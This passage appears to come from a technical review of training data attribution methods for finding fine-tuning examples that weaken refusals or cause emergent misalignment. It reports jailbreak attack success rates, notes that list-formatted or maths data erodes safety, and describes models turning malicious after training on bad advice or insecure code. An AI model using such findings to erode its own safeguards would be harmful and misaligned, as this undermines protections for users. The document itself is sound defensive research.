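| Dolly | Harmful term only | 4.9% | 47.9% | 8.2% |
| Dolly | Two-sided | 53.3% | 17.5% | 8.2% |

The two-sided score worked well, while the one-sided score ranked the examples backwards. The paper's headline figure of over 70% comes from a different method, which matches hidden states instead of gradients and reached 71.0% on Alpaca but only 31.8% on Dolly.

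These runs were very short, so the starting gradients had to stay informative for only a few updates, which fits the lazy picture. One pass through 100 examples in batches of 20 takes five steps. In a separate test, five steps on the top examples were enough for a success rate of 48.8%, compared with 7.3% for the bottom ones.

Much of the effect also came from the format of the examples. The top examples included many lists and maths problems, and 100 random maths problems from Alpaca gave a success rate of 56.3%, not far below the gradient selection. Rewriting the answers in a random selection as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. Selecting by the score therefore found examples that weaken safety, but a simple rule about format would have found many of them too.

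### How SimpleLoRIF compresses gradients

Reddy and colleagues extended the approach to a dataset of nearly a million examples. A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so storing one per example is impractical. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, produces a much smaller summary:

1. It runs the example through the model and computes gradients for only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up most of a language model.
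2. In each linear layer, the gradient is a matrix built from the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. SimpleLoRIF multiplies both by fixed random matrices, which gives a 32 × 32 matrix regardless of the layer's size. On average, this preserves dot products.
3. It approximates that matrix as the product of two vectors, u and v, with 32 entries each. This is rank-1 storage, and it takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.
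4. To compare two texts, it calculates (u · u′)(v · v′) for each layer and adds up the results. The total equals the dot product of the two compressed gradients.

The original LoRIF method also corrects for curvature by giving less weight to directions in which the loss bends sharply. Reddy and colleagues dropped this correction because they needed only a ranking, but that doesn't fully justify dropping it, since the correction can change the ranking too. They chose four blocks by testing how well the score predicted which new maths questions a model would solve after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684 and two gave 0.65, while six or eight added little. The best number of blocks for safety data might be different.

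### SafeTulu

They applied the method to Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. The query was 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, SafeRLHF, grouped into clusters. They scored each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster, removed the highest-scoring 20%, and called the remainder SafeTulu.

All the gradients came from Qwen 3 0.6B, which had not been fine-tuned on Tulu 3. The filtered data was then used to train larger models from three families. This is a harder test than scoring the data with the model to be trained, because the scores use neither that model's training path nor its starting weights.

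The comparison models were trained either on all the data or on what remained after removing 20% of it. The removed 20% was chosen at random, by a content judge (Qwen 3 8B) that rated it least safe, or by He and colleagues' two-sided score. The table gives success rates for an automated attack called GCG, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All data | Random | Content judge | He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
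|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate in every row. It also had the lowest rate on a second attack, ActorBreaker, where it was 2 to 6 percentage points below the content judge. Scores on general, maths, coding and medical benchmarks mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. The "up to 22%" in the paper's abstract is a relative reduction, from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen.

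The ranking was still useful over 2,297 training steps, far more than He and colleagues' five to 25. This is the best evidence that a score computed before fine-tuning can be good enough in practice. It doesn't show that such a score is the best available, because the study didn't compare it with gradients from a later checkpoint.

Gradient filtering's advantage over the content judge also depends on how much data one removes. On Llama 3.2 1B, gradient filtering lowered the GCG success rate from 38.0% to 35.0% at 5% removal, 33.7% at 10% and 30.3% at 20%. Filtering with the judge gave 36.3%, 35.0% and 39.0%. The two methods are within each other's margins of error at 5% and 10%, and differ clearly only at 20%.

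By then, the judge may have been choosing partly at random. It rated examples in whole numbers from 0 to 5, with ties broken at random, and it removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different subsets, including maths, code and science. Random tie-breaking would produce such even rates if the judge had given almost everything in those subsets the same rating. A judge with a finer scale might do better.

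At 40% removal, both methods left the model no safer than training on all the data, with success rates of 39.0% for gradient filtering and 43.0% for the judge. Reddy and colleagues suggest that filtering eventually removes data that supports safety, and their figures fit this. Even at 20% removal, gradient filtering removed about 40% of two subsets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, and one of the removed examples they print is a refusal of a harmful request. SafeTulu's score doesn't subtract a safe term, so a refusal may score highly just because it concerns a harmful topic.

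### Activations instead of gradients

Base-model measurements can use activations instead of gradients, as in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). The researchers prompt a model to give answers that show a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and answers that don't. The difference between the average activations is the persona vector for that trait. They then run a training example through the model and measure how far its activations extend along the vector, relative to a baseline. This projection difference estimates how much training on the example would strengthen the trait.

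*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that projection difference is a first-order approximation to an influence score whose query is a direction in the activations, such as a persona vector, instead of a particular answer.

Anthropic reports that the method predicted well which datasets would induce which traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers also tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations. Models trained on examples with a high projection difference showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, and those trained on examples with a low projection difference typically showed less. This held even after a language model had filtered out examples that openly displayed the trait. Because this test retrained models, as the SafeTulu experiment did, it is better evidence than a correlation alone.

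Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a case where the method separates bad data from good but fails to rank the bad data. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on two versions of data for each of 12 false facts. One version came from instructing a model to assert the false fact, and the other from describing a coherent world in which it was true. The instructed version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. On the base model, both versions scored higher than matched true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but about the same as each other. Content filters also failed to identify which version was worse.

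Another base-model measurement in the same paper predicted misalignment better. Across maths, trivia, cooking and sports, the less the model believed the wrong answers before fine-tuning, the more misaligned it became afterwards, with correlations above 0.7 on two sets of test questions. In maths, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% for mildly wrong data to over 60% for the most wrong. For the 12 false facts, however, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues related misalignment to how much the model still believed the truth after training, which nobody can measure in advance.

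Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict which test questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. They ran only the questions through the model, without any answers, and fitted a regression to the alignment scores that the fine-tuned model later received. The regression explained 20–50% of the variation in scores across questions it had not seen. This shows that the starting model contains information about where misalignment will appear. But the method scores questions rather than training examples, so it can't identify data to remove. Zhang and colleagues also point out that if the starting model alone determined the scores, different bad datasets would produce nearly the same pattern, and they don't.

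### Weakened refusals are an easier target

These results mostly concern general safety erosion, which is the main objection to relying on them. A base-model score might detect that a maths problem will weaken refusals but miss that insecure code will make a model advocate enslaving humanity. Reddy and colleagues accept this distinction, and suggest that the link between insecure code and later harmful answers is more indirect and depends more on the particular model and its stage of training. In their own experiments, scores computed before fine-tuning barely detected that link.

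The difference has a plausible explanation. A chat model that refuses a harmful request can often answer it too, and whether it does may depend on the first few words of its response. He and colleagues suggest that their selected examples shift those words from an apology to something like the start of a list. The link between ordinary, compliant answers and harmful compliance would then already exist in the starting weights, so a gradient computed on those weights can reflect it. When someone asks a chat model how to make a quick buck, there is no refusal to remove, so the model has to start giving a different kind of advice, which has little in common with insecure code on the surface.

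Base-model scores may still predict emergent misalignment despite this objection. Persona vectors for traits such as evil exist before fine-tuning, and if bad data pushes the model along them from the first step, that push should be detectable in the starting gradients. Kowal and colleagues found that projection difference works well when the training data is close to the behaviour in question and less well when it is far from it. If the same holds for gradients, base-model scores should do better on reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared within a few steps in most models, than on insecure code.

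## The case for measuring on the fine-tuned model

The main argument for final-checkpoint scores is that the fine-tuned model already gives malicious advice, so the search for causes can start from that behaviour. A base-model score has to detect the link between insecure code and malicious advice before the model gives any. Final-checkpoint scores have also done well in retraining tests on emergent misalignment. Their weakness is that they measure how an example affects a model that is already misaligned, which may differ from how it affected the model earlier in training.

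### Why the query favours the misaligned model

Paulo and colleagues' query, described earlier, depends on differences in alignment score between a model's ten answers to the same question. The judge, Qwen 3 32B, gives scores from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). Before fine-tuning, their main model, OLMo 3 7B-SFT, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. If nine answers score 9 and one scores 8, the average is 8.9 and the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The query then mostly reflects whatever lowered that one answer's score by a point. If five answers score 1 and five score 8, as might happen after fine-tuning, the weights are −3.5 and 3.5, and the query contrasts harmful with harmless advice.

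We can compute the gradient of the misaligned model's harmful answers on the base model, but this gives the parameter change that most quickly makes those answers more likely for the base model, which may just be one that copies their length or bluntness. When computed on the misaligned model, the gradient more plausibly involves whatever fine-tuning changed.

This argument is strongest if fine-tuning creates something new, and weaker if bad data amplifies a harmful persona that the base model already has. Paulo and colleagues mention the second explanation, but their experiments don't test it.

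### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics into machine learning. The formula comes from calculating how the trained weights would change if one training example counted slightly more.

Let J(w) be the average training loss, and let w\* be the weights that minimise it. Giving example z a small extra weight ε changes the quantity to minimise to J(w) + ε ℓ(w, z). At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

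∇J(w) + ε ∇ℓ(w, z) = 0.

As ε increases from zero, the minimum moves. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε shows how fast:

H (dw/dε) + ∇ℓ(w\*, z) = 0, so dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w\*, z).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the query gradient shows that the extra weight lowers the query loss by about

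ε ∇q(w\*) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w\*, z).

This is the one-step rule with the inverse Hessian inserted. Suppose a model has two weights, and the training loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The query gradient is (5, 1), example A has gradient (2, 0), and example B has gradient (0, 3). The plain dot products are 10 for A and 3 for B. With the inverse Hessian, A's score falls to 0.1 while B's stays at 3. A's gradient lies along the first weight, where any movement sharply raises the loss on the rest of the data, so A hardly moves the minimum.

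### How EK-FAC approximates the Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) approximates the Hessian with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

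EK-FAC first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is computed as if the model's outputs were a linear function of its weights. Unlike the Hessian, this matrix never has negative curvature. EK-FAC then ignores interactions between layers, so the matrix has one block per layer.

The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. If these two were statistically independent, the layer's block would be the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients do. (A Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other.) For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices together have about 34 million. Inverting the block would then require inverting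 only the two small matrices.

Because the independence assumption is only roughly true, EK-FAC keeps the directions implied by the small matrices but remeasures the curvature along each one from data. Finally, damping adds a constant λ to every curvature to avoid dividing by zero along perfectly flat directions.

### Why a single-epoch run breaks the assumption

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that this minimum is unique. Paulo and colleagues trained for one epoch on 5,900 examples in batches of 16, or about 369 steps. The learning rate rose for 10 steps and then fell steadily to zero, so the weights would have stopped changing whether or not the loss had reached a minimum. LoRA also rules out a unique minimum, because doubling every entry of the matrix B and halving every entry of A leaves their product, and therefore the model, unchanged.

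At such weights the Hessian may have zero or negative curvature in some directions, and the classical formula is then undefined, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out. The damped Gauss-Newton matrix still gives a number, but *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that this number approximates the "proximal Bregman response function" rather than the effect of retraining without the example. This function is the change in the weights that comes from starting at the final model and putting extra weight on the example, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions or moving far from the current weights.

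Because the estimate is local to the trained weights, Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss important nonlinear events in training, such as a global rearrangement of a model's representation. If emergent misalignment comes from such a rearrangement, the examples that triggered it might look unimportant afterwards.

The theoretical defence of measuring on the fine-tuned model applies to long runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that, under smoothness and other assumptions, tracking an example's effect through every training step converges to the influence-function formula. A run of 369 steps may end well before it converges.

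Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that influence functions also can't account for when an example appeared in training. Under the schedule above, an example in the last four batches is trained on at about 1% of the peak learning rate or less, so it can hardly affect the final model, but its influence score doesn't reflect this. The problem is less serious for filtering data, because the order usually changes when the model is retrained, so an example's average effect over many orders matters more.

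### Sensitivity instead of contribution

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, interpret a final-checkpoint score more modestly, as a measure of how sensitive the final model is to a training example. Someone who has only that model can't determine how much the example contributed to it.

Wei and colleagues propose further training as the standard for measuring a model's sensitivity to a training example. They train one copy of the final model further on all the data and another on all the data except that example. The sensitivity is the difference between the two copies' outputs. Both copies get further training because a model that hasn't converged would change with more training anyway. Averaging over many random data orders removes much of the remaining noise.

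Common gradient methods approximate this procedure. A linear approximation of the training loss around the final weights gives the dot product of the two gradients, and adding curvature gives influence functions. Neither approximation requires the model to have converged, although the usual influence formula drops a term that is zero only at convergence.

Wei and colleagues tested these approximations on tables of data, images and film-review sentences, averaging over 100 random orders. On the tables, dot products sometimes agreed closely with further training at first, but agreed less as training went on. Influence functions agreed more steadily, but never as closely as the dot products at their best. On images and text, all the methods agreed much less closely.

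Sensitivity and contribution could differ greatly in emergent misalignment. Suppose an example pushes the model strongly towards misalignment early in training, and by the end of the run the model predicts that kind of answer almost perfectly. The example's gradient is then close to zero, so its dot product with the query is small even though its contribution was large. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it divides by the length of each gradient, but it can't correct for a change in direction. Avoiding the problem may be a reason to prefer cosine similarity for finding causes, even though dot products were generally better at predicting sensitivity in Wei and colleagues' tests.

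### The bad-advice experiments

Retraining can check whether sensitivity is a good enough substitute for contribution. Paulo and colleagues did this with three of OpenAI's datasets, which contain wrong advice about cars, careers and education. Each has 6,000 examples, of which they held back 100. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B-SFT with rank-32 LoRA and built the query from ten answers to each of 44 test questions. They then scored every training example using gradients from the last checkpoint, filtered the data by score, and retrained from the original model 12 times for each filter.

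In the career-advice test described earlier, removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that WildGuard, the content judge, rated least harmful raised it only to about 47%.

Simple alternative explanations don't account for these differences. The results were much the same when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to give every run the same number of updates. Ranking examples by their length or training loss predicted little or nothing. The query uses the same 44 questions as the later test, but this overlap doesn't seem to explain the results, because a query built from half the questions worked as well on the full set. Queries about safety also predicted answers about the model's worldview almost as well as worldview queries did, and vice versa.

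These tests involve only the two ends of the ranking, so they don't show whether it is useful in between. Paulo and colleagues therefore divided the ranking into tenths and trained a model on each tenth alone. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential gave one about 20 points lower. Between them, the rate mostly rose with influence, though not at every step. The rate also rose when the data was ranked by WildGuard, but usually less steeply.

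The differences are larger here than in the removal test because bad advice is highly redundant. Training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Removing the most influential fifth still leaves 4,720 bad examples, far more than it takes to cause misalignment. With only 5% of the data, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which examples were chosen.

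Removing the least influential examples makes the model worse, which redundancy doesn't explain. Those examples may dilute the effect of the others. One of the most influential examples tells a digital strategist to avoid all formal education and post on social media at random. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for something advanced. The second answer is unhelpful, but a well-meaning person might give it, so training on it could pull the model back towards ordinary advice.

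However, training on the low-influence examples alone still produced a misaligned model, so low influence doesn't make an example harmless. The main exception was the bottom 1%, which barely raised the misalignment rate even when the researchers repeated it to fill a full-length run. The top 1%, repeated in the same way, produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did.

The 295 examples in the 5% result take only 19 steps in batches of 16. If misalignment developed about as quickly in the full run, the model had already been misaligned for most of the run when Paulo and colleagues measured its gradients. Yet those late gradients predicted which examples would misalign a fresh copy of the original model. This is good evidence that, for bad advice, a ranking made long after the model became misaligned can still identify the examples that caused it.

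It might not hold for insecure code, where misalignment appears later and the training data has less in common with the test questions. The score also succeeds partly because it identifies examples that teach the narrow task well. Training on the least influential fifth reduced bad advice within the training domain from about 95% to just under 80%.

The influence scores don't show what makes an example influential. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety and potential for harm. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence did.

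### Does the Hessian help?

EK-FAC worked only slightly better than gradient cosine similarity, which leaves out the Hessian. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in *Under the Influence*, where they trained GPT-2-style models from scratch. They trained each model with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to check that the model had learned it from those sentences. K-FAC, the version without the eigenvalue correction, was best at finding the relevant sentences for all four grammatical patterns. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of their three methods. They also note that earlier work on fine-tuning often found no difference between EK-FAC and methods that use no Hessian.

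Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) offer a possible explanation in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They argue that the Hessian of a LoRA-tuned model tends to have low rank, so the loss is flat in almost every direction. Damping gives all the flat directions the same curvature, λ, so the inverse Hessian only rescales them. This explanation is incomplete, because for the Gauss-Newton matrix the training gradients lie in the directions that are not flat. In those directions, the correction disappears only if λ is large compared with the curvature.

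A more accurate Hessian might still help. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) cautions that influence scores may tolerate some errors in the curvature but be very sensitive to others. For bad advice, though, the near-tie suggests the choice of Hessian matters less than the choice of query or checkpoint.

### Harmful content and harmful effect

Paulo and colleagues' clearest evidence that influence differs from harmful content comes from the dataset of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the bad advice from the good better than EK-FAC did, with a higher AUC. When each method removed the fifth of the data it ranked highest, all of what WildGuard removed was bad advice, compared with 96% of what EK-FAC removed. Bad advice then made up about 38.5% of the data left by EK-FAC and 37.5% of the data left by WildGuard, but the models trained on the data left by EK-FAC were slightly less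 misaligned.

The difference in misalignment was small, but it was the opposite of what the AUCs would predict. EK-FAC must have removed bad examples that did more damage than those WildGuard removed. This advantage exists only when a filter removes part of the bad data and so has to choose which bad examples to remove. If the aim is to remove the entire bad half, separating good from bad accurately matters more, and WildGuard should do better.

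Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence methods can be very poor at telling harmful training data from benign. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples and 230 benign ones, then used each method to look for the training examples most responsible for a harmful answer. The three gradient methods picked out a harmful example at most 7.3% of the time, while comparing the model's internal representations of the texts succeeded 97.7% of the time. With equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, all the methods succeeded more than 90% of the time.

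This is a serious reason to doubt that a final-checkpoint score can find a few bad examples in a large dataset, but it doesn't directly contradict Paulo and colleagues' results. In the harmful-data test, Li, Zhao and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential and did not retrain to check. Their query was also a single harmful answer, so it could match benign examples that shared its format. In one case, the gradient methods traced step-by-step instructions for insider trading to benign examples about recycling paper and linear regression. Contrasting good and bad answers should reduce such matches. For two of their four grammatical patterns, Sindlinger and colleagues found the relevant data only after subtracting the influence on a matching incorrect sentence.

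### Transfer between models

Different models often rank the same examples differently, which suggests that influence scores don't depend mostly on the examples' content. Paulo and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, using gradient cosine similarity, and all ten became misaligned. On the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and education advice, some pairs of models had negative correlations. Two fine-tuning runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between runs accounts for only part of the disagreement.

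In retraining, scores from another model were still useful but usually worked less well than the model's own. When the researchers filtered data for OLMo, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B, that model's own scores generally produced the largest gap between removing the most and least influential examples. Scores did not transfer reliably better within a family than between families, and scores that transferred well from one model to another did not necessarily transfer well in the other direction.

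The agreement between seeds mildly supports using base-model scores. The runs share a starting model and a dataset but take different paths through training, so much of the ranking may already be fixed when training begins. But Paulo and colleagues measured every run after it had become misaligned. The rankings might agree because the runs produced similar models, even if a ranking computed from the starting weights would be different.

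### The missing comparison

Paulo and colleagues did not compute a base-model or checkpoint-summed score, so their results show that the last checkpoint is useful but not that it is the best place to measure. A direct comparison would use the same judged answers as the query, recompute all the gradients at the starting weights, and repeat the filtering and retraining. Their method also needs a finished misaligned run before it can score anything, which is practical for a short LoRA run but much less so when each training run takes a lot of compute.

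There is some evidence from outside emergent misalignment that measuring at a single checkpoint misses much of the training data's effect. In *Bergson*, the paper on the software library that Paulo and colleagues used, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was 0.257 for EK-FAC at the final checkpoint and 0.983 for a method that tracks each example's effect through the entire training run. Because the second method predicted the outcomes almost perfectly, random variation between the runs can't explain why EK-FAC did so much worse.

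## The case for adding up influence over checkpoints

Unlike a score from a single set of weights, a score summed over checkpoints can reflect the influence of an example that matters only during a transition, if a checkpoint was saved during it. However, a simple sum ignores how one training step changes the effect of later ones. Methods that use more compute try to account for this.

### Dividing up the fall in query loss

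Suppose training takes n steps, uses one example per step, and moves the weights from w₀ to wₙ. TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, divides the resulting fall in the query loss among the training examples. In its idealised form, an example's score is the sum of the falls at the steps that trained on it:

TracInIdeal(z) = Σ [q(wₜ) − q(wₜ₊₁)], over the steps t that use z.

Each step uses exactly one example, so adding up the scores of all the examples counts every step once. The intermediate terms then cancel:

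[q(w₀) − q(w₁)] + [q(w₁) − q(w₂)] + … + [q(wₙ₋₁) − q(wₙ)] = q(w₀) − q(wₙ).

The paper's main lemma is that the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in query loss. An example that raised the query loss gets a negative score.

Computing the idealised score means evaluating the query after every step, so the query has to exist before training starts, which is impractical if it consists of the finished model's own answers. Pruthi and colleagues therefore replace each fall with its first-order approximation, the one-step rule:

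TracIn(z) = Σ ηₜ ∇q(wₜ) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), over the steps t that use z.

This is the total influence I(z) that a base-model score tries to approximate from w₀ alone.

The approximation also makes it possible to divide a batch's effect among its examples. A step on b examples produces a single change in the query loss, with no obvious way to split it. But the batch gradient is the average of the b individual gradients, so the first-order fall in query loss is a sum of b terms, one for each example. Each term is the dot product of that example's gradient with the query gradient, multiplied by η/b. Some examples in a batch can therefore be scored as lowering the query loss and others as raising it.

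### From every step to a few checkpoints

TracIn still needs the weights at every step. TracInCP, the practical version, uses k saved checkpoints. If ŵᵢ stands for the weights at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ for the step size leading up to it, the score is

TracInCP(z) = Σ ηᵢ ∇q(ŵᵢ) · ∇ℓ(ŵᵢ, z), for i from 1 to k.

The derivation assumes that training visits every example exactly once between checkpoints. A single-epoch fine-tuning run visits each example only once in total, so it could satisfy this assumption with only one checkpoint, at the end. Pruthi and colleagues point out that only the lemma depends on the assumption. Without it, TracInCP estimates the influence an example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint.

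This second reading suits data filtering, since retraining usually changes the order of the examples. In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd note that TracIn can give two identical examples scores that differ by several orders of magnitude because the examples were in different batches. TracInCP gives them the same score, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report that it routinely outperforms TracIn. TracInCP can also score examples that were never in the training data.

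### What changes under Adam

The formulas above are for plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square. It moves the weight by the average gradient divided by the square root of the average square.

The division can change how examples rank. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 1), one example has gradient (10, 0) and another has (0, 1). Their plain dot products with the query are 10 and 1. If the roots of the average squares are 20 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, dividing by them turns the example gradients into (0.5, 0) and (0, 2). The scores become 0.5 and 2, which reverses the order. This correction requires saving Adam's averages with each checkpoint.

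The running average of the gradient also delays an example's effect. At a common setting, only a tenth of the gradient acts at the example's own step, and about 65% has acted after ten steps. A ten-step delay is negligible over a long run, but it matters in the insecure-code runs described earlier, which last only 40 steps.

Pruthi and colleagues expect the practical form of TracInCP to stay the same under other optimisers, but Hammoudeh and Lowd think the formula would have to change significantly. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) provides some indirect evidence for Hammoudeh and Lowd's view. It estimates a dataset's influence by training the finished model to do worse on that dataset ("unlearning" it) and measuring how much the model's loss on a test set changes. On a test of toxic language, the estimates had a correlation of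 0.42 with the results of retraining when the unlearning used Adam, and −0.15 when it used plain gradient steps. However, both versions used the same learning rate, which may have been too low for the plain steps.

### Which checkpoints are informative

Pruthi and colleagues ran their own experiments on image classifiers. They gave wrong labels to a tenth of the training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and tried to find the mislabelled images by scoring each image's influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth of TracInCP's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions and another method. Weighting all the checkpoints equally gave similar results to weighting them by learning rate.

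More of the mislabelled deer and frogs were in the top tenth of the ranking at the 30th checkpoint, and more of the mislabelled trucks were there at the 150th. Pruthi and colleagues think this is because the model learns to recognise different classes at different times. Similarly, if a model learns to write insecure code before it becomes misaligned, examples that teach the coding skill might rank higher at early checkpoints.

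The network trained on handwritten digits was small enough to compute TracIn at every step and compare it with the checkpoint version. A single checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the full score better than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the match, especially checkpoints where the loss was falling quickly. Choosing these worked better than spacing the same number evenly, because the loss flattens and the gradients become small late in training.

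Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the advice as favouring checkpoints where the loss on the *query* changes most. For emergent misalignment, this is a better rule than picking the checkpoints where the *training* loss falls fastest. In most of the insecure-code runs, the model had learned nearly all of the coding skill by the last safe checkpoint, so choosing by training loss could select the period in which the model learns to write flawed code and miss the one in which it becomes malicious.

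### A worked example

A model with three weights is enough to show how a base-model score can fail. The weights a, b and c start at 0.1, 0.1 and 0. There are two training examples and a query:

- Example A has loss (1 − ab)²/2.
- Example B has loss (1 − c)²/2.
- The query has loss (1.2 − ab − 0.2c)²/2.

Training on A pushes the product ab towards 1, and training on B pushes c towards 1. The query loss depends much more on ab than on c, so the model learns most of the behaviour from A. But training on A starts slowly, because the gradient with respect to a is proportional to b and the gradient with respect to b is proportional to a. While both are small, neither changes much.

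The dot product with the query gradient is r(1 − ab)(a² + b²) for A and 0.2r(1 − c) for B, where r = 1.2 − ab − 0.2c. If training alternates between A and B with a step size of 0.01, the middle checkpoint below comes after about 230 steps on each example, and the end after about 425.

| Checkpoint | a, b, c | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Middle | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
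| End | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.0009 | 0.00004 |
| Sum of all three | | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Sum without the middle | | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The base-model score is ten times higher for B than for A. Over the whole path, though, A lowers the query loss by about 0.52 and B by about 0.19, which add up to the total fall of 0.71, as the lemma requires. No dot product changes sign. The base-model score misranks the two only because A's influence grows more than tenfold while B's fades.

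The three checkpoints together give the right order, but without the middle one the order reverses. Nor would any intermediate checkpoint do. After 100 steps on each example, the dot products are 0.13 for A and 0.07 for B. If that checkpoint replaced the middle one, the sums would be 0.15 for A and 0.31 for B, which is still the wrong way round. About four-fifths of A's contribution comes between steps 120 and 300. **A checkpoint has to fall inside the transition, or the sum may be no better than the base-model score.**

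The last checkpoint alone would also rank A first, by a factor of about 20, so the example is a stronger argument against measuring at the start than against measuring at the end. But the final dot products are tiny, and in a real model noise could easily hide differences of that size. At the last checkpoint, cosine similarity is 0.99 for A and 0.14 for B.

The lemma also provides a way to detect missing checkpoints. One multiplies each checkpoint's dot products by the total step size of the stretch it represents, adds up the results, and compares the sum with the measured fall in query loss. If the last checkpoint represented the whole run here, the sum would be 0.004 instead of 0.71, so something important must have happened earlier. However, checkpoints can pass this test and still give the wrong shares of influence. If the middle checkpoint represents everything before it and the last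 one represents the rest, the sum is 0.63, fairly close to 0.71, but B's share is only 0.02 when it should be 0.19.

### Saving checkpoints during a misalignment run

The query loss is a better guide to where the transition is than the misalignment rate, because a rate based on a judge's cut-off score could put the onset too late. In the example, the training loss falls fastest at the start, whereas the query loss falls fastest after about 190 steps on each example, well within the period when A has most of its effect. For a language model, the equivalent would be to track the log-probability of a fixed set of harmful answers throughout the run and keep the checkpoints where it rises fastest.

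The harmful answers usually come from the finished model, so nobody can track them during the first run. One solution is to save checkpoints often and choose which to use afterwards. This takes little storage with LoRA, because a checkpoint needs to contain only the small added matrices.

Adding up influence over checkpoints may be impossible with a model that runs on someone else's servers. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to get intermediate versions of GPT-4o by splitting the training data and fine-tuning on one piece after another, such as 100 examples at a time. Pieces that were too small produced no measurable change, pieces that were too large skipped over the transition, and they gave up on finding the right size.

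### How an early step changes later ones

TracIn credits an example only with the fall in query loss at the steps that train on it. But each step also changes the weights that every later step starts from. It can make later examples more effective, or teach something they would have taught anyway.

In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) define trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence, which includes these effects. It is the change in the final query loss if training skips example z only at step s and otherwise proceeds as before, with the same batches in the same order. They trace the idea to Hara and colleagues (2019).

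Computing it exactly would require a new run for every example and step, but there is an approximation. Skipping z at step s leaves the weights displaced by δ = ηₛ∇ℓ(wₛ, z). At the next step, the displaced run computes its gradient at slightly different weights, and the difference between the two gradients is about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of that batch's loss. The displacement therefore becomes

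δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ,

where I is the identity matrix. Repeating this for every remaining step, and multiplying by the query gradient at the end, gives

influence of z at step s ≈ ηₛ ∇q(wₙ) · (I − ηₙ₋₁Hₙ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ∇ℓ(wₛ, z).

This is called unrolled differentiation because it differentiates through the whole sequence of training steps. TracIn leaves out the product of (I − ηH) terms. It also takes the query gradient at each step, whereas the unrolled formula takes it only at the end.

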